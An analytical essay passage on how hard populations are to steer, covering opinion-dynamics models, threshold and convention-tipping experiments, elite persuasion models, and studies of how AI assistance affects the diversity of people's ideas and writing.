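The number of people a controller needs is a more concrete measure of how hard a population is to control. *Controlling a Social Network of Individuals with Coevolving Actions and Opinions* (Raineri, Ye and Zino, 2025) models people who choose between two actions, such as using disposable or reusable cups, and hold an opinion about the choice. They want to act like those around them, agree with what they hear, and keep their actions and opinions consistent. Everybody starts out using and favouring one option. The controller then adds a committed minority who always use the other option, speak up for it, or do both. The size of that minority is the measure of how hard the population is to control.

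If everyone is connected to everyone else, a group that only sets an example must exceed half the population. A group that also states its opinions can be smaller, depending on λ and β. λ is how far people's opinions follow their own actions instead of other people's opinions, and β is how much weight people give to others' opinions compared with others' actions. The paper's formula gives a minimum group size of about 36 per cent when λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, and about 20 per cent when λ is 0.2 and β is 0.8.

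The researchers also used a real network of contacts among 84 people in a village in rural Malawi. A minority of 20 people (23.8 per cent) could convert the rest, but the controller needed 22 when it chose the most central villagers. Controlling people's opinions but not their actions did not work, however many people the controller chose.

It is usually impossible to take over a fifth of a village in this way, so *On a Closed-Loop Controller for the Coevolutionary Model of Actions and Opinions* (Raineri, Ye and Zino, 2026), by the same team, studies a controller that only sends messages. Each broadcast replaces what its recipients would have heard from their peers. Control effort is the number of recipients at each time step, added up over all steps, so reaching 30 people for 100 steps takes an effort of 3,000. One version of the controller broadcasts to the same people throughout. The other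 checks the population regularly and drops recipients when it can do so without losing progress.

The researchers compared the two methods on simulated networks of 200 people. On networks with random connections, dropping recipients reduced the effort by 4 to 7 per cent, and everyone had changed their action after 28 steps with either method. On "small-world" networks, where people's contacts tend to know one another, the reductions were 6, 11 and 26 per cent in three settings, and the change took between 75 and 138 steps. In the Malawi village, the reduction reached about 50 per cent. The way people are connected can therefore greatly affect how long steering takes.

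Raineri and colleagues also prove that the controller can eventually stop broadcasting and the new consensus will persist. The controller has to keep broadcasting for a while after the last person has changed their behaviour, because opinions lag behind and people might otherwise switch back. This is a strong result, but it assumes an innovation rate of zero.

Neither paper tests the claim that diversity protects people. Both start with a population in complete agreement, and neither compares a mixed population with a uniform one while holding everything else fixed. They vary the network and the values of λ and β, but in the broadcast simulations every person has the same λ and the same β.

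The 2025 equations allow a rough check. Take a large population in which everyone is connected, and let half have λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6 while the other half, who are easier to sway, have λ = 0.2 and β = 0.8. If the committed minority comes equally from both halves, it has to make up about 26 per cent of the population. If everyone instead had the average values of 0.3 and 0.7, it would have to make up about 28 per cent. The mixed population is slightly easier to steer because the easily swayed half changes first and then helps to bring over the others. A controller that could tell the halves apart would need only about 24 per cent if it recruited entirely from the half that is harder to sway. This example uses only one pair of values, but it shows that mixing people does not always increase the size of the committed minority needed.

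### A riot that depends on one person

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described a much more dramatic version of this effect in 1978. In his model, each member of a crowd joins a riot once a certain number of others, their threshold, have joined. Suppose that 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts alone, the person with threshold 1 joins next, and then the person with threshold 2 joins those two. The riot grows until all 100 have joined.

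If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first rioter still starts, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one participant. The average threshold has risen by only 0.01. Diversity can therefore make a population harder to predict, even where it makes the population easier to move. A controller who knew the crowd's average threshold, or even its rough spread, could not tell which of the two outcomes to expect.

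A uniform crowd with nearly the same average threshold is very hard to set off. If all 100 people have a threshold of 50, a controller has to bring in 50 agitators before anyone else joins. In the diverse crowd with the altered threshold, one agitator would restart the chain. The thresholds don't have to be evenly spaced for a few agitators to set off a diverse crowd. If each person's threshold is a random number from 0 to 99, all 100 join without help less than 3 per cent of the time, but on average five or six agitators are enough to bring in everyone.

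The effort needed to control a population depends mainly on the gaps between people's thresholds. A crowd whose thresholds rise in small steps needs little intervention, but the controller must supply the missing people at each wide gap. Similarly, in the network model, neighbouring opinions must be close enough for influence to pass between them. Diversity can create gaps or fill them, so the number of different kinds of people is not enough to tell whether diversity will make control harder or easier.

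Lock-in also depends on whether the chain can run backwards. If people abandon a practice in the same way that they took it up, a crowd with evenly spaced thresholds is equally easy to lead into a new state and out of it, while a crowd with identical thresholds of 50 is hard to move in either direction.

### If tailoring becomes cheap

Where people do need different interventions, how much their diversity protects them depends on the cost of each extra intervention. Suppose a population contains 1,000 kinds of people, and preparing a message for each kind costs £10,000. Preparation alone then costs £10 million, and a campaign might well target a few large groups and ignore the rest. If an AI model can write each version for ten pence, all 1,000 cost £100, and the number of kinds hardly matters.

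The volume of communication is no longer a serious obstacle either. Suppose a service sends 200 words a day to each of ten million users. At five letters a word and Ashby's 2 bits a letter, it transmits about 20 billion bits a day, more than 50,000 times what his general could dictate.

But a controller that writes more messages still has to know which kind of person it is dealing with and which message works on that kind. With 1,000 kinds and 1,000 messages there are a million combinations, and trying each one on 100 people takes 100 million trials. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run that many if people's reactions were visible immediately, as clicks are. It would take far longer to learn which messages had a lasting effect on beliefs, and people's circumstances might have changed by then.

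A chatbot may avoid much of this work by behaving like the bacterium. It can try an argument, notice that the user objects, and try another, without classifying the person. Experiments on persuasion would have to test whether such tailoring persuades people better than one good message, because the law of requisite variety assumes that it does.

Learning from reactions has a limit that Ashby identified in simpler machines. A thermostat detects a cold draught only once the water has begun to cool, so it cannot hold the temperature perfectly constant. The steadier it keeps the temperature, the less information it receives about what is disturbing the water. Similarly, an assistant that kept its users' behaviour very uniform would see few signs of who was about to change, unless it could also observe their reasons or circumstances.

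Tailoring also risks exposure. A politician who promises different things to different towns is exposed when the towns compare promises, which is why the model of lying penalises inconsistent lies. Private conversations with a chatbot are harder to compare than posters or broadcasts, so AI could reduce this risk as well as the work of writing tailored messages. Users who published their conversations would restore some of the risk.

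Being able to tailor messages easily doesn't help a controller with people whom no available message would move. In one of Ashby's tables, the regulator has four possible responses, but none produces a particular target outcome. In persuasion, a row without the target outcome might represent someone who distrusts the messenger or never uses the product. To change what that person does, the controller would need something other than a better message, such as a friend's influence, a payment or a threat.

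## Would a controller want everyone to be the same?

A controller that could make everyone alike might still prefer not to. Uniformity suits a controller whose aims never change, but one that may later want people to support something else would have to undo its own work, and a united public is harder to sway than a divided one.

### Keeping both options cheap

An economic model from December 2025 addresses this question for an elite that governs by majority consent. The public faces one yes-or-no question, and *p* is the share of people who answer yes. In each period, circumstances determine which policy the elite prefers, just as a government might favour free trade in one decade and tariffs in the next. The elite can then move opinion from *p* to *p*′, at a cost that rises faster than the distance moved, and it enacts whichever policy has a majority. If opinion is tied, the elite chooses.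 Opinion stays at *p*′ until somebody pays to move it again.

Suppose that getting the preferred policy is worth 1 and that moving opinion from *p* to *p*′ costs *k*(*p*′ − *p*)². With opinion at 50 per cent, the elite can have either policy without spending anything, so it has no reason to move opinion again. One can prove from the model that no other level of opinion is worth more to a single elite, and that it never pushes opinion further from an even split.

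The elite may even benefit from weakening support for a policy it currently likes. Suppose 30 per cent of people favour yes, *k* is 10, and the elite wants no, which already has a majority. There is an even chance that the elite will want yes next year. If it waits, the 20-point shift it may then need will cost 0.4, or 0.2 on average. If it raises support for yes to about 37 per cent now, it spends 0.04, and the remaining shift would cost 0.18 next year, or 0.09 on average. The expected total falls from 0.2 to 0.13. This saving depends on large shifts costing disproportionately more than small ones. If cost were proportional to distance, the elite would do better to wait, and if it then needed a majority for yes, it would still raise support only to 50 per cent.

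When persuasion is cheaper, the elite is willing to act on more lopsided opinion. In the two-year example, it acts in advance only if opinion lies within √(1.5/*k*) of an even split. At *k* = 25 that is about 24 points, and at the lower cost of *k* = 4 the elite acts wherever opinion starts. In numerical solutions over longer periods, the elite similarly leaves most majorities alone when persuasion is expensive but soon moves them towards an even split when it is cheap.

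The general proof that cheaper persuasion leads to larger steps is less convincing because it holds the value of future positions fixed. Cheaper persuasion also makes waiting less costly. In the two-year example these two effects cancel, so an elite that prepares at all covers a third of the distance whatever *k* is.

### When a rival takes turns in power

The model then adds a second elite that always wants the opposite policy, has the same persuasion technology and governs every other period. An evenly split public now helps the rival as much as the incumbent, so an incumbent with a favourable majority may want to enlarge that majority.

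The incumbent's majority is safe if overturning it would cost the rival more than the policy is worth. With the values above, overturning a majority at distance *d* from one half costs the rival *kd*². The rival breaks even when *d* is √(1/*k*), and the model assumes that it then leaves opinion alone. The two positions at this distance are called *semi-locks*. At *k* = 25, they are 30 and 70 per cent.

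Suppose 60 per cent of people favour yes, and the incumbent wants yes and has an 80 per cent chance of still wanting it when the rival governs. If the incumbent does nothing, the rival can overturn the majority at a cost of 0.25. If the incumbent spends 0.25 to raise support to 70 per cent, it gains an 80 per cent chance of a policy worth 1. A single elite with the same prospects would have moved opinion slightly the other way, to about 58 per cent. The semi-lock can also work against the elite that built it, because if the incumbent comes to want no, the rival will want yes and can leave the majority in place.

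The table shows what it costs to make a 60 per cent majority safe.

| Cost of persuasion (*k*) | Safe positions | Cost of securing a 60% majority |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% and 60% | 0 |
| 25 | 30% and 70% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 18% and 82% | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0% and 100% | 0.64 |
| Below 4 | None | Impossible |

When rivals share the technology, cheaper persuasion makes lock-in more expensive, because the safe distance grows faster than the cost per unit of distance falls. At *k* = 4, only unanimity is safe, and an incumbent with an 80 per cent chance of keeping its aim would still pay for it. Just below 4, even unanimity is not safe. An incumbent with an even chance of keeping its aim would give up on lock-in sooner, once *k* fell below about 8.6.

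The numerical results for a long series of turns are mixed. When persuasion is expensive, there are wide ranges of opinion that neither elite tries to shift. When it is cheap, opinion moves to an even split because no majority can deter the other side. At costs in between, opinion may become more or less divided, depending on the stakes, the elites' patience and how predictable their aims are.

However, rivals may not have equally good technology. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) warns that contests of persuasion could come to depend on access to the most powerful AI systems. If the incumbent's *k* is 4 and the rival's is 25, then 70 per cent is still a safe majority, and the incumbent can reach it from 60 per cent for only 0.04. A low *k* therefore favours lock-in when only one side has it and works against lock-in when both do.

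### More than one question

An even split on one question provides little diversity. It has an entropy of 1 bit, or two effective variants, and the same people may agree about everything else. A semi-lock at 70 per cent still has an entropy of 0.88 bits, so a survey of diversity would barely detect it.

The model also counts how many people are on each side, but not how firmly they hold their views. Two hostile camps of equal size would be very hard to shift, so the elite needs a large group of people near the middle who can be persuaded. The model also leaves out the harm division can do, such as political violence, which might make a real elite prefer more agreement.

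When there are many questions, a controller may not need to change opinions. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, study an agenda setter who puts one proposal after another to a vote. They prove that she gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial policy, provided voters' preferences meet a condition that holds in many settings with several dimensions, including the division of money.

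In a simplified example, voters look no further than the next vote. Three voters hold £30 each and the agenda setter holds £10. She proposes £35 each for the first two voters, nothing for the third and £30 for herself. She next offers the first voter £40 and the third £5, leaving the second with nothing and herself with £55. She can then offer the second voter £5 and the third £10, leaving the first with nothing and herself with £85. Each proposal passes because two of the three voters gain from it. Ali and colleagues' result is stronger because it holds for voters who anticipate the agenda setter's later proposals. The method works because the voters' interests differ. If they gained and lost together, she would have no minority to take from.

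People who are alike can also resist together. Bidner and Izadi (2025), in *Nation-State Building*, quote the sociologist Charles Tilly's remark that a homogeneous population presented rulers with "the risk of a common front against royal demands". In their model, a shared language and schooling leave citizens' preferences unchanged but make it easier for them to organise. When citizens are organised enough to threaten a revolt, the elite has to buy them off with

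*G* = *y* / (1 + β*q*/(1 − β))

where *y* is what they could seize by revolting, *q* is the chance in each period that they can organise, and β is the weight they give to the next period. A higher *q* lowers the payment because citizens who expect to be paid often will accept less each time.

With *y* at 10 and β at 0.9, the elite has to pay a fragmented population that can organise one year in ten 5.3 each time it does, or 0.53 a year on average. It has to pay a more uniform population that can organise every other year 1.8 each time, or 0.91 a year. Uniformity costs the elite more on average but makes each payment smaller. Smaller payments are worth the extra cost only if the elite must maintain the capacity to make its largest payment even in years when the population can't organise. In this example, the elite gains from making its citizens more alike only if maintaining that capacity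 costs more than about 0.11 per unit of payment.

### When uniformity pays

The argument for an even split applies only if the controller's goal might change. An elite that always wants a yes vote doesn't need to be able to switch the majority to no. Under majority rule, though, it still has little reason to seek unanimity, since 51 per cent support produces the same policy as 100 per cent. It would want a larger majority if support tended to erode, or if each additional supporter were worth something, as each convert is to a missionary church. A recommender that profits from predictable users also has a fixed goal, but users can be predictable without being alike.

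A controller that values every convert and has no rival can pursue unanimity and expect nobody to spend money reversing it. It would still have to keep working to maintain uniformity, because people go on inventing alternatives. A controller that can rule without consent does not need majority support. It can leave opinions alone and enforce the behaviour it wants, or impose uniformity because uniform subjects are easier to administer.

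### Learning from people who are alike

Even a controller with a fixed goal needs to know how people would respond if it changed something. Suppose all of a service's users are young people who live in cities. The service can learn how they respond to an offer, but not how much of that response comes from their age and how much from where they live. To separate the two, it needs some older city dwellers or some young villagers.

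*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) formalizes this argument. A system serves *T* users in turn, and the expected benefit of each choice is a weighted sum of features of the user and the item, with weights the system has to learn. Its *regret* is the total benefit lost compared with always making the best choice. A "greedy" system always picks whatever looks best on current evidence and never experiments.

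If the features vary a little at random, the greedy system does almost as well as any other method could. Its regret grows no faster than about the cube root of *T*, the number of users, whereas the previous bound was the square root. For a million users, the bounds are 100 and 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Without such variation, a greedy system can settle on a poor choice and lose the same amount on every later user.

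A controller can make up for missing diversity by experimenting. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2017) also finds that a greedy system may never discover the best policy if its users are not diverse enough. It proposes an algorithm that starts greedily and experiments deliberately only when the evidence suggests that the greedy approach is failing. Uniformity therefore makes information harder to get, but not impossible, and part of the burden falls on the users who receive the experimental choices.

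*Performative Learning Theory* (2026) considers systems whose predictions change the people they are about. It derives bounds in which more aggressive intervention improves outcomes but makes what the system has learned less reliable for new cases. This trade-off between changing people and learning from them is not quite the same as a loss caused by people being alike. Once a population has become uniform and stopped changing, a controller can easily predict its next choice, but still learns little from that choice about what people would do under a different policy.

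Copying destroys information in another way. In the simplest models covered by the survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), people choose between two options one after another, and each has some private evidence and can see the earlier choices. If the private evidence is right 70 per cent of the time, and people follow their own evidence when undecided, everyone copies the crowd once one option leads by two choices. This happens after three or four choices on average, and the crowd settles on the worse option about 16 per cent of the time. Later choices add no information, so a controller would learn no more from watching a million of them than from watching the first few.

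Varied tastes can prevent this, because some people will go against the crowd. The survey reports that observers can keep learning when tastes vary continuously, but not when there are only a few types of people and private evidence has limited strength. Diversity also makes choices harder to interpret, since an unusual choice may reflect either unusual taste or new evidence. *Social diversity for reducing the impact of information cascades on social learning* (2018) treats this ambiguity as noise on a communication channel. The noise makes each choice less informative but stops people from copying blindly, which helps in large populations and may hurt in small ones.

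An AI that learns from everyone and advises everyone can reduce independent information, much as copying does. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, the outcome depends on how quickly the AI retrains. If it retrains slowly, some ways of weighting people's beliefs improve collective learning across a range of plausible social networks. If it retrains too quickly on beliefs it has already shaped, almost no weighting does so reliably. Separate local systems, each trained on people who know about a particular topic, improve learning even when they update quickly. Replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one topic. Because the AI ends up with the same belief as the population, its operator would be misinformed whenever the population was.

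Repression creates a similar problem by making people appear more alike than they are. Citizens who fear punishment hide their views, which leaves less useful information for training a ruler's AI. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how people censor themselves or switch to puns, euphemisms and words that sound like forbidden ones, so censorship software encounters fewer clear examples of dissent.

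Yang tested the argument with an AI experiment and data on censorship in China. According to an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), the AI censored less accurately where there had already been more censorship and repression. Accuracy fell further during crises, when people revealed what they really thought and a ruler would most need to know it. More data did not easily solve the problem, but data from the free world helped. A single government can therefore use foreign data to make up for some of the diversity it has suppressed at home, but it could not do so if the rest of the world had become uniform too.

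## What happens when people and AI models interact in experiments?

Experimenters can run several histories side by side and compare how they turn out after different starts. Nobody can do this with a real culture, because it has only one history. Experimenters can also change the number of dissenters, or add or remove an AI model, while keeping everything else the same.

### Eight histories of the same songs

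In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website where 14,341 people, most of them under 25, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. One visitor in five saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world. The first time, each visitor saw the songs in a random order. The second time, visitors who could see the download counts saw the most downloaded songs at the top of the list.

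In every world of both experiments, the counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less popular. They also made success harder to predict, because different songs did well in different worlds even though the researchers had assigned visitors at random. Both effects were stronger when the most popular songs were listed first. The songs that people chose most often on their own rarely did very badly, and those they chose least often rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible.

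However, each world collected only about 800 to 1,000 downloads, or roughly 20 per song, and van de Rijt (2019) argues in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* that the effects of early accidents were already fading. In 15 of the 16 worlds, the popularity of songs matched independent listeners' tastes more closely in the second half of the downloads than in the first. When songs were listed in random order, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78, about what a same-sized sample of independent listeners would produce. When the most popular songs were listed first, it rose only from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with 0.75 for independent listeners. Sorting by popularity seems to have slowed the correction.

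Van de Rijt's condition for lock-in is that the next person chooses the less-liked option with a probability at least as high as its share of past choices. Pólya's urn is on this boundary, because the chance of drawing red equals the share of red balls. Suppose only 15 per cent of people would choose an option on their own, but 95 of the first 100 happen to choose it. If each later person's chance of choosing it is the average of 15 per cent and its current share, the next person has a 55 per cent chance of choosing it, so its share falls. It loses its overall majority after about 520 choices in total, but its share takes about 10,000 to fall to 23 per cent.

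Salganik and Watts (2008) ran a harsher test in *Leading the Herd Astray*, which had 12,207 participants. They inverted the popularity ranking that visitors saw, giving the most popular song the lowest download count and the least popular song the highest. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But when van de Rijt compared the 20 pairs in which a worse song had received a better one's count, the worse song's lead always shrank. Although the best song had started at the bottom of the list, visitors in both worlds downloaded it more often than the worst song in the second half of the experiment, by 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

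Van de Rijt also tested seven new pairs of pictures, music clips or texts. Each trial gave the less-liked option a false early lead and continued until the result settled. The better-liked option won every time.

These results apply to choices where an option's popularity doesn't make it more valuable, alternatives stay easy to find and nobody punishes people for being different. Van de Rijt explicitly excludes other cases. A keyboard layout or a side of the road to drive on is more useful when others choose it too, so these experiments do not show that people would correct a bad convention.

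### When a quarter of the group dissents

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) studied choices that pay off only if others make them too. The researchers put 194 people into ten online groups and repeatedly paired them at random within each group. Both members of a pair saw the same picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group quickly settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name.

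In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent, on average only 6 per cent of the other members had adopted the new name by the end. Some people switched but later switched back, so the old convention behaved as an attractor. In groups with 25 to 27 per cent confederates, between 72 and 100 per cent of the other members adopted the new name, and with 31 per cent everyone did. Two of the groups differed by only one confederate, and the attempt to change the name succeeded only in the group with the extra one.

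A minority can win in this game because people judge what is common from limited experience. The researchers' model, in which people remember about 12 encounters, correctly predicted 80 per cent of choices. If people use whichever name was more common in their last 12 encounters, they switch when at least seven of those were with dissenters. This happens about 1.4 per cent of the time when dissenters make up a quarter of the group, but only 0.07 per cent of the time when they make up 15 per cent. Each person who switches gives others more encounters with the new name, so the rare early switches can lead to more.

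Centola and colleagues warn that 25 per cent is not a universal threshold. Nobody in their game had a reason to care which name the group adopted, whereas people can be strongly attached to a custom or a moral rule. But when they gave the people in their model a bias towards the established name, the minority needed to replace it grew only slightly.

To change such a convention, a controller mainly has to recruit a quarter of the group. The new name would then take almost no effort to maintain, as with Sweden's driving side, and would withstand any later group of dissenters smaller than a quarter.

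### The same game among AI agents

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) replaced the people with copies of an AI model. Two agents at a time each picked a letter from a list of ten. They gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch, and each could see a record of its own last five rounds. The prompt did not mention that the agents belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, groups of 24 agents agreed on one letter by about round 15. Groups of 200 took a similar number of rounds.

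Some letters won far more often than others across repeated runs, although each should have won equally often if they were interchangeable. With the whole alphabet to choose from, groups always settled on A, which individual agents already preferred. Groups also favoured particular letters even when individual agents had no measurable preference at the start.

The bias developed through the agents' responses to their own histories. In one test with the letters Q and M, an agent's first choice was M 50.8 per cent of the time. After an agent played M against Q and then Q against M, it chose M next 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped in its history, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. By the third round, agents chose M 56 per cent of the time overall, and later interactions reinforced the lead. Testing one agent before it interacted with others would not have revealed the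 bias.

The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 per cent of the group, or one agent in 48, to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on whether the agents had settled on their favoured letter. Groups of Llama-3.1 agents that started in complete agreement on the less favoured letter abandoned it without any dissenters, so even unanimity did not make that convention stable. A controller could therefore choose a model that makes some conventions much easier to establish and others much harder to remove.

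The thresholds may not apply to human populations. All the agents in a group were copies of one model, so they shared the same leaning, as in the simulation by Qiu and colleagues, whereas people's leanings differ and partly cancel out. The agents also did nothing outside the game and could not leave it. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the thresholds may not apply to current AI agents either. Ashery and colleagues propose testing mixed groups of people and models next.

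### Writers with the same assistant

Most experiments on AI and human diversity involve creative work, where people aren't rewarded for matching each other. For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third wrote without help, a third could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

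Access to up to five AI-generated ideas raised the stories' ratings for novelty by 8 per cent and for usefulness by 9 per cent, and the least creative writers gained the most. But the stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, each story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with up to five. Similarity scores for stories written without AI spanned 8.1 points, so the increases were about 11 and 9 per cent of that range. The effect is small, but it came from only a few sentences of AI text.

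The likely cause is anchoring. Stories by writers with access to AI were about 5 per cent more similar to the AI's ideas than stories by writers without it. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using AI while readers get a narrower range of stories. In *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), they and other researchers also report higher quality and lower diversity in humorous caption contests and collaborative storytelling.

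In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had 61 university students list creative uses for an everyday object and work on a product design problem every day for a week. Half of the students could use ChatGPT from the second day to the sixth. The average similarity of the object uses started at about 0.35 in both groups, on a scale where 1 means identical. On the sixth day, it was 0.53 with ChatGPT and 0.38 without. The convergence was clear, perhaps because students could take whole answers from ChatGPT instead of a starting idea.

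AI suggestions can also make people's writing converge toward a particular culture's style. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) gave 118 people in India and the United States writing tasks related to their own cultures, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions led Indian participants to adopt Western styles, changing both what they wrote about and how they wrote it. They also improved Americans' efficiency more than Indians'. The AI's defaults acted much like the developer's fixed point *C* in the model by Tomašev and colleagues, although nobody had to choose Western writing as a target.

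### Groups that were already converging

Other experiments found that AI made people's ideas more varied. Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) collected 3,414 responses from 844 volunteers for *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*. Participants ranked six suggested uses for an object such as a tyre or a bottle, then submitted one of their own. In the control condition, the six suggestions were the latest ideas from earlier participants. In the other conditions, a few or many of them came from ChatGPT, either labelled as AI ideas or unlabelled. Each participant's idea became an example for later participants, in chains of 20.

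Without AI, the ideas became more alike as the chains continued. The difference between two ideas fell by an average of 0.39 points per step, on a scale where unrelated ideas score about 100. With many AI ideas, this trend disappeared, and the difference rose by 0.14 to 0.18 points per step, which is close to no change. The AI ideas may have interrupted a process in which people copied one another, much as migration raised diversity in the simulations by Deffner and colleagues.

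The overall effect was modest. Two random ideas from the condition with many labelled AI ideas differed more from each other than two from the comparison condition about 66 per cent of the time. Without labels, the figure was 63 per cent. Showing people only a few AI ideas had a smaller effect when the ideas were unlabelled and no clear effect when they were labelled. On average, the AI examples did not change how creative people's own ideas were.

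In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) let stories develop for 25 rounds on a five-by-five grid. Each participant chose a story from a neighbouring position in the previous round and elaborated on it. One network contained only people, one contained only GPT-4o, and one contained both. All three started from a story about John, who cannot find his key because his cat is playing with it.

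The stories in the AI-only network were the most varied at first, but their diversity fell by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. Diversity rose by 0.098 in the mixed network, whose stories ended up the most varied. People tended to keep John, the cat and the keys, while GPT-4o tended to drop them and move towards space, dreams and celestial dancing. In the mixed network, people preserved parts of earlier stories while GPT-4o kept adding new material.

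Each kind of network seems to have run only once, which seriously weakens this evidence. A grid of 25 positions over 25 rounds produces 625 stories, exactly the number reported for each of the single-type networks. The music experiment needed eight worlds to show how much identical starts can diverge by chance. The paper also describes the mixed network as half human, but its totals imply that people wrote 254 of the stories and GPT-4o wrote 371.

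*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, a 2026 review, concludes that groups of AI models lose diversity when left to themselves, while mixed groups of people and AI models can stay diverse the longest. Its claim about mixed groups relies on Shiiku and colleagues, who ran each network only once, which is not enough to establish a general pattern.

### Why the results differ

The comparison groups explain much of the disagreement:

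| Experiment | Where AI entered | Compared with | Diversity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi and Hauser | Story ideas on request | People writing alone | Lower |
| Liu and colleagues | ChatGPT for whole tasks | People working alone | Lower |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Examples mixed with other people's | People seeing only one another's ideas | Higher |
| Shiiku and colleagues | Neighbours' stories | People-only and AI-only networks | Higher by the end |

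People working alone start from many different ideas, and giving them all the same AI model adds a common influence. People who see one another's work already have a common influence, and their ideas become less varied as they copy one another. Suppose people working alone produce the equivalent of 50 equally common ideas, people copying one another produce five, and an AI model offers 15. The model would then reduce the variety of ideas in the first group and increase it in the second.

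Both situations occur in society. Ashkinaze and colleagues argue that many more people see AI-written material than produce it, and that they see it mixed with other people's work. But a student who asks a chatbot for an essay plan is more like one of Doshi and Hauser's writers. The rule also has exceptions, since the researchers who ran the story experiment found narrowing even in collaborative storytelling.

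An AI model can supply unfamiliar material at first and repeat itself later, so a one-off test could miss both the early gain and the later decline. The chains in Ashkinaze's experiment restarted after 20 responses, so they could not show what would happen once people had seen most of what ChatGPT tended to suggest. GPT-4o's drift towards space stories suggests that a model can run short of new material.

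*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) found that AI help improved essays but made their structure more alike, though some aspects of structure were much more resistant than others. A different prompt to the same model made the structure more varied instead. Whoever writes an assistant's hidden instructions may therefore be able to make its users' work more or less alike without retraining the model.

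The measure of diversity also affects the result, especially in Shiiku's experiment, which compared the words in the stories and gave more weight to words that few stories used. Under this measure, two stories with different plots count as fairly similar if both mention John and his keys, and two stories about space can count as different if they use different words. Part of the rise in diversity in the mixed network may therefore reflect how quickly GPT-4o dropped the opening story's vocabulary.

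*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the wider disagreement to confusion between novelty, which belongs to a single work, and diversity, which belongs to a population. The distinction is useful, but it does not explain the conflicting results here. Doshi and Hauser measured novelty and diversity separately, as did Ashkinaze and colleagues, and the two studies still found opposite effects on diversity.

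These four experiments used models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, which are now well behind the best available. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) notes that earlier research on repetitive AI output tested particular models at one moment, so it could not show whether the problem was getting better or worse. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that most studies put a person in charge, with AI assisting, while people increasingly contribute to work that AI mostly does. A person who adds one idea near the start of such work may have little influence on the result.

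### Taking the AI away

If people become more varied again when they stop using an AI model, the controller must keep them using it to maintain their convergence. Liu and colleagues tested this by taking ChatGPT away on the seventh day and testing the students again on the thirtieth. The table shows the results for the object task. Similarity is on the scale used above, and the last two columns give the paper's measure of how much identical text the answers shared.

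| Day | Similarity, ChatGPT group | Similarity, control group | Shared text, ChatGPT group | Shared text, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, with ChatGPT | 0.53 | 0.38 | 7.95 | 3.13 |
| 7, without | 0.36 | 0.33 | 3.74 | 2.76 |
| 30, without | 0.39 | 0.33 | 2.34 | 1.45 |

The paper concludes that homogeneity persists, but about four fifths of the gap between the groups disappeared within a day, both in similarity and in shared text. By day 30, the gap in similarity was about two fifths of its day-6 size, and the gap in shared text was still about a fifth. On a third measure, the spread of the answers on a map of their meanings, the groups barely differed on day 7, but the ChatGPT group had a narrower spread on day 30.

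The lasting effect is possible but uncertain, because the last test used a single object, a sponge, and students may have used ChatGPT for other work during the month. A group of 31 students provides 465 pairs to compare, but each student appears in 30 of them, so one student with unusual answers affects all 30. A statistical test that treated every pair as independent would make a small difference look much more certain than it is. A convincing follow-up would need more students, several objects and a record of the students' AI use between tests.

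People could also find it hard to give up an assistant even if their ideas quickly became varied again. In one of the experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people worked on reading comprehension problems, about half of them with AI help at first. On the last three problems, which everyone did unaided, those who had lost the AI skipped more problems and solved fewer (76 per cent, compared with 89 per cent in the control group). Earlier experiments in the paper found similar effects with mathematics.

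Such a loss would make leaving harder if it lasted, but this experiment measured it only right after the AI was removed. After five days with ChatGPT, Liu's students lost the advantage it had given them when they worked without it, but they still did about as well as students who had never had access to it.

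## Has behaviour become more alike since recommenders and AI models spread?

Most of these experiments lasted a few weeks or less. Records of everyday life cover millions of people over many years, but much else changes in that time, so any convergence could have several causes.

### What people type to ChatGPT

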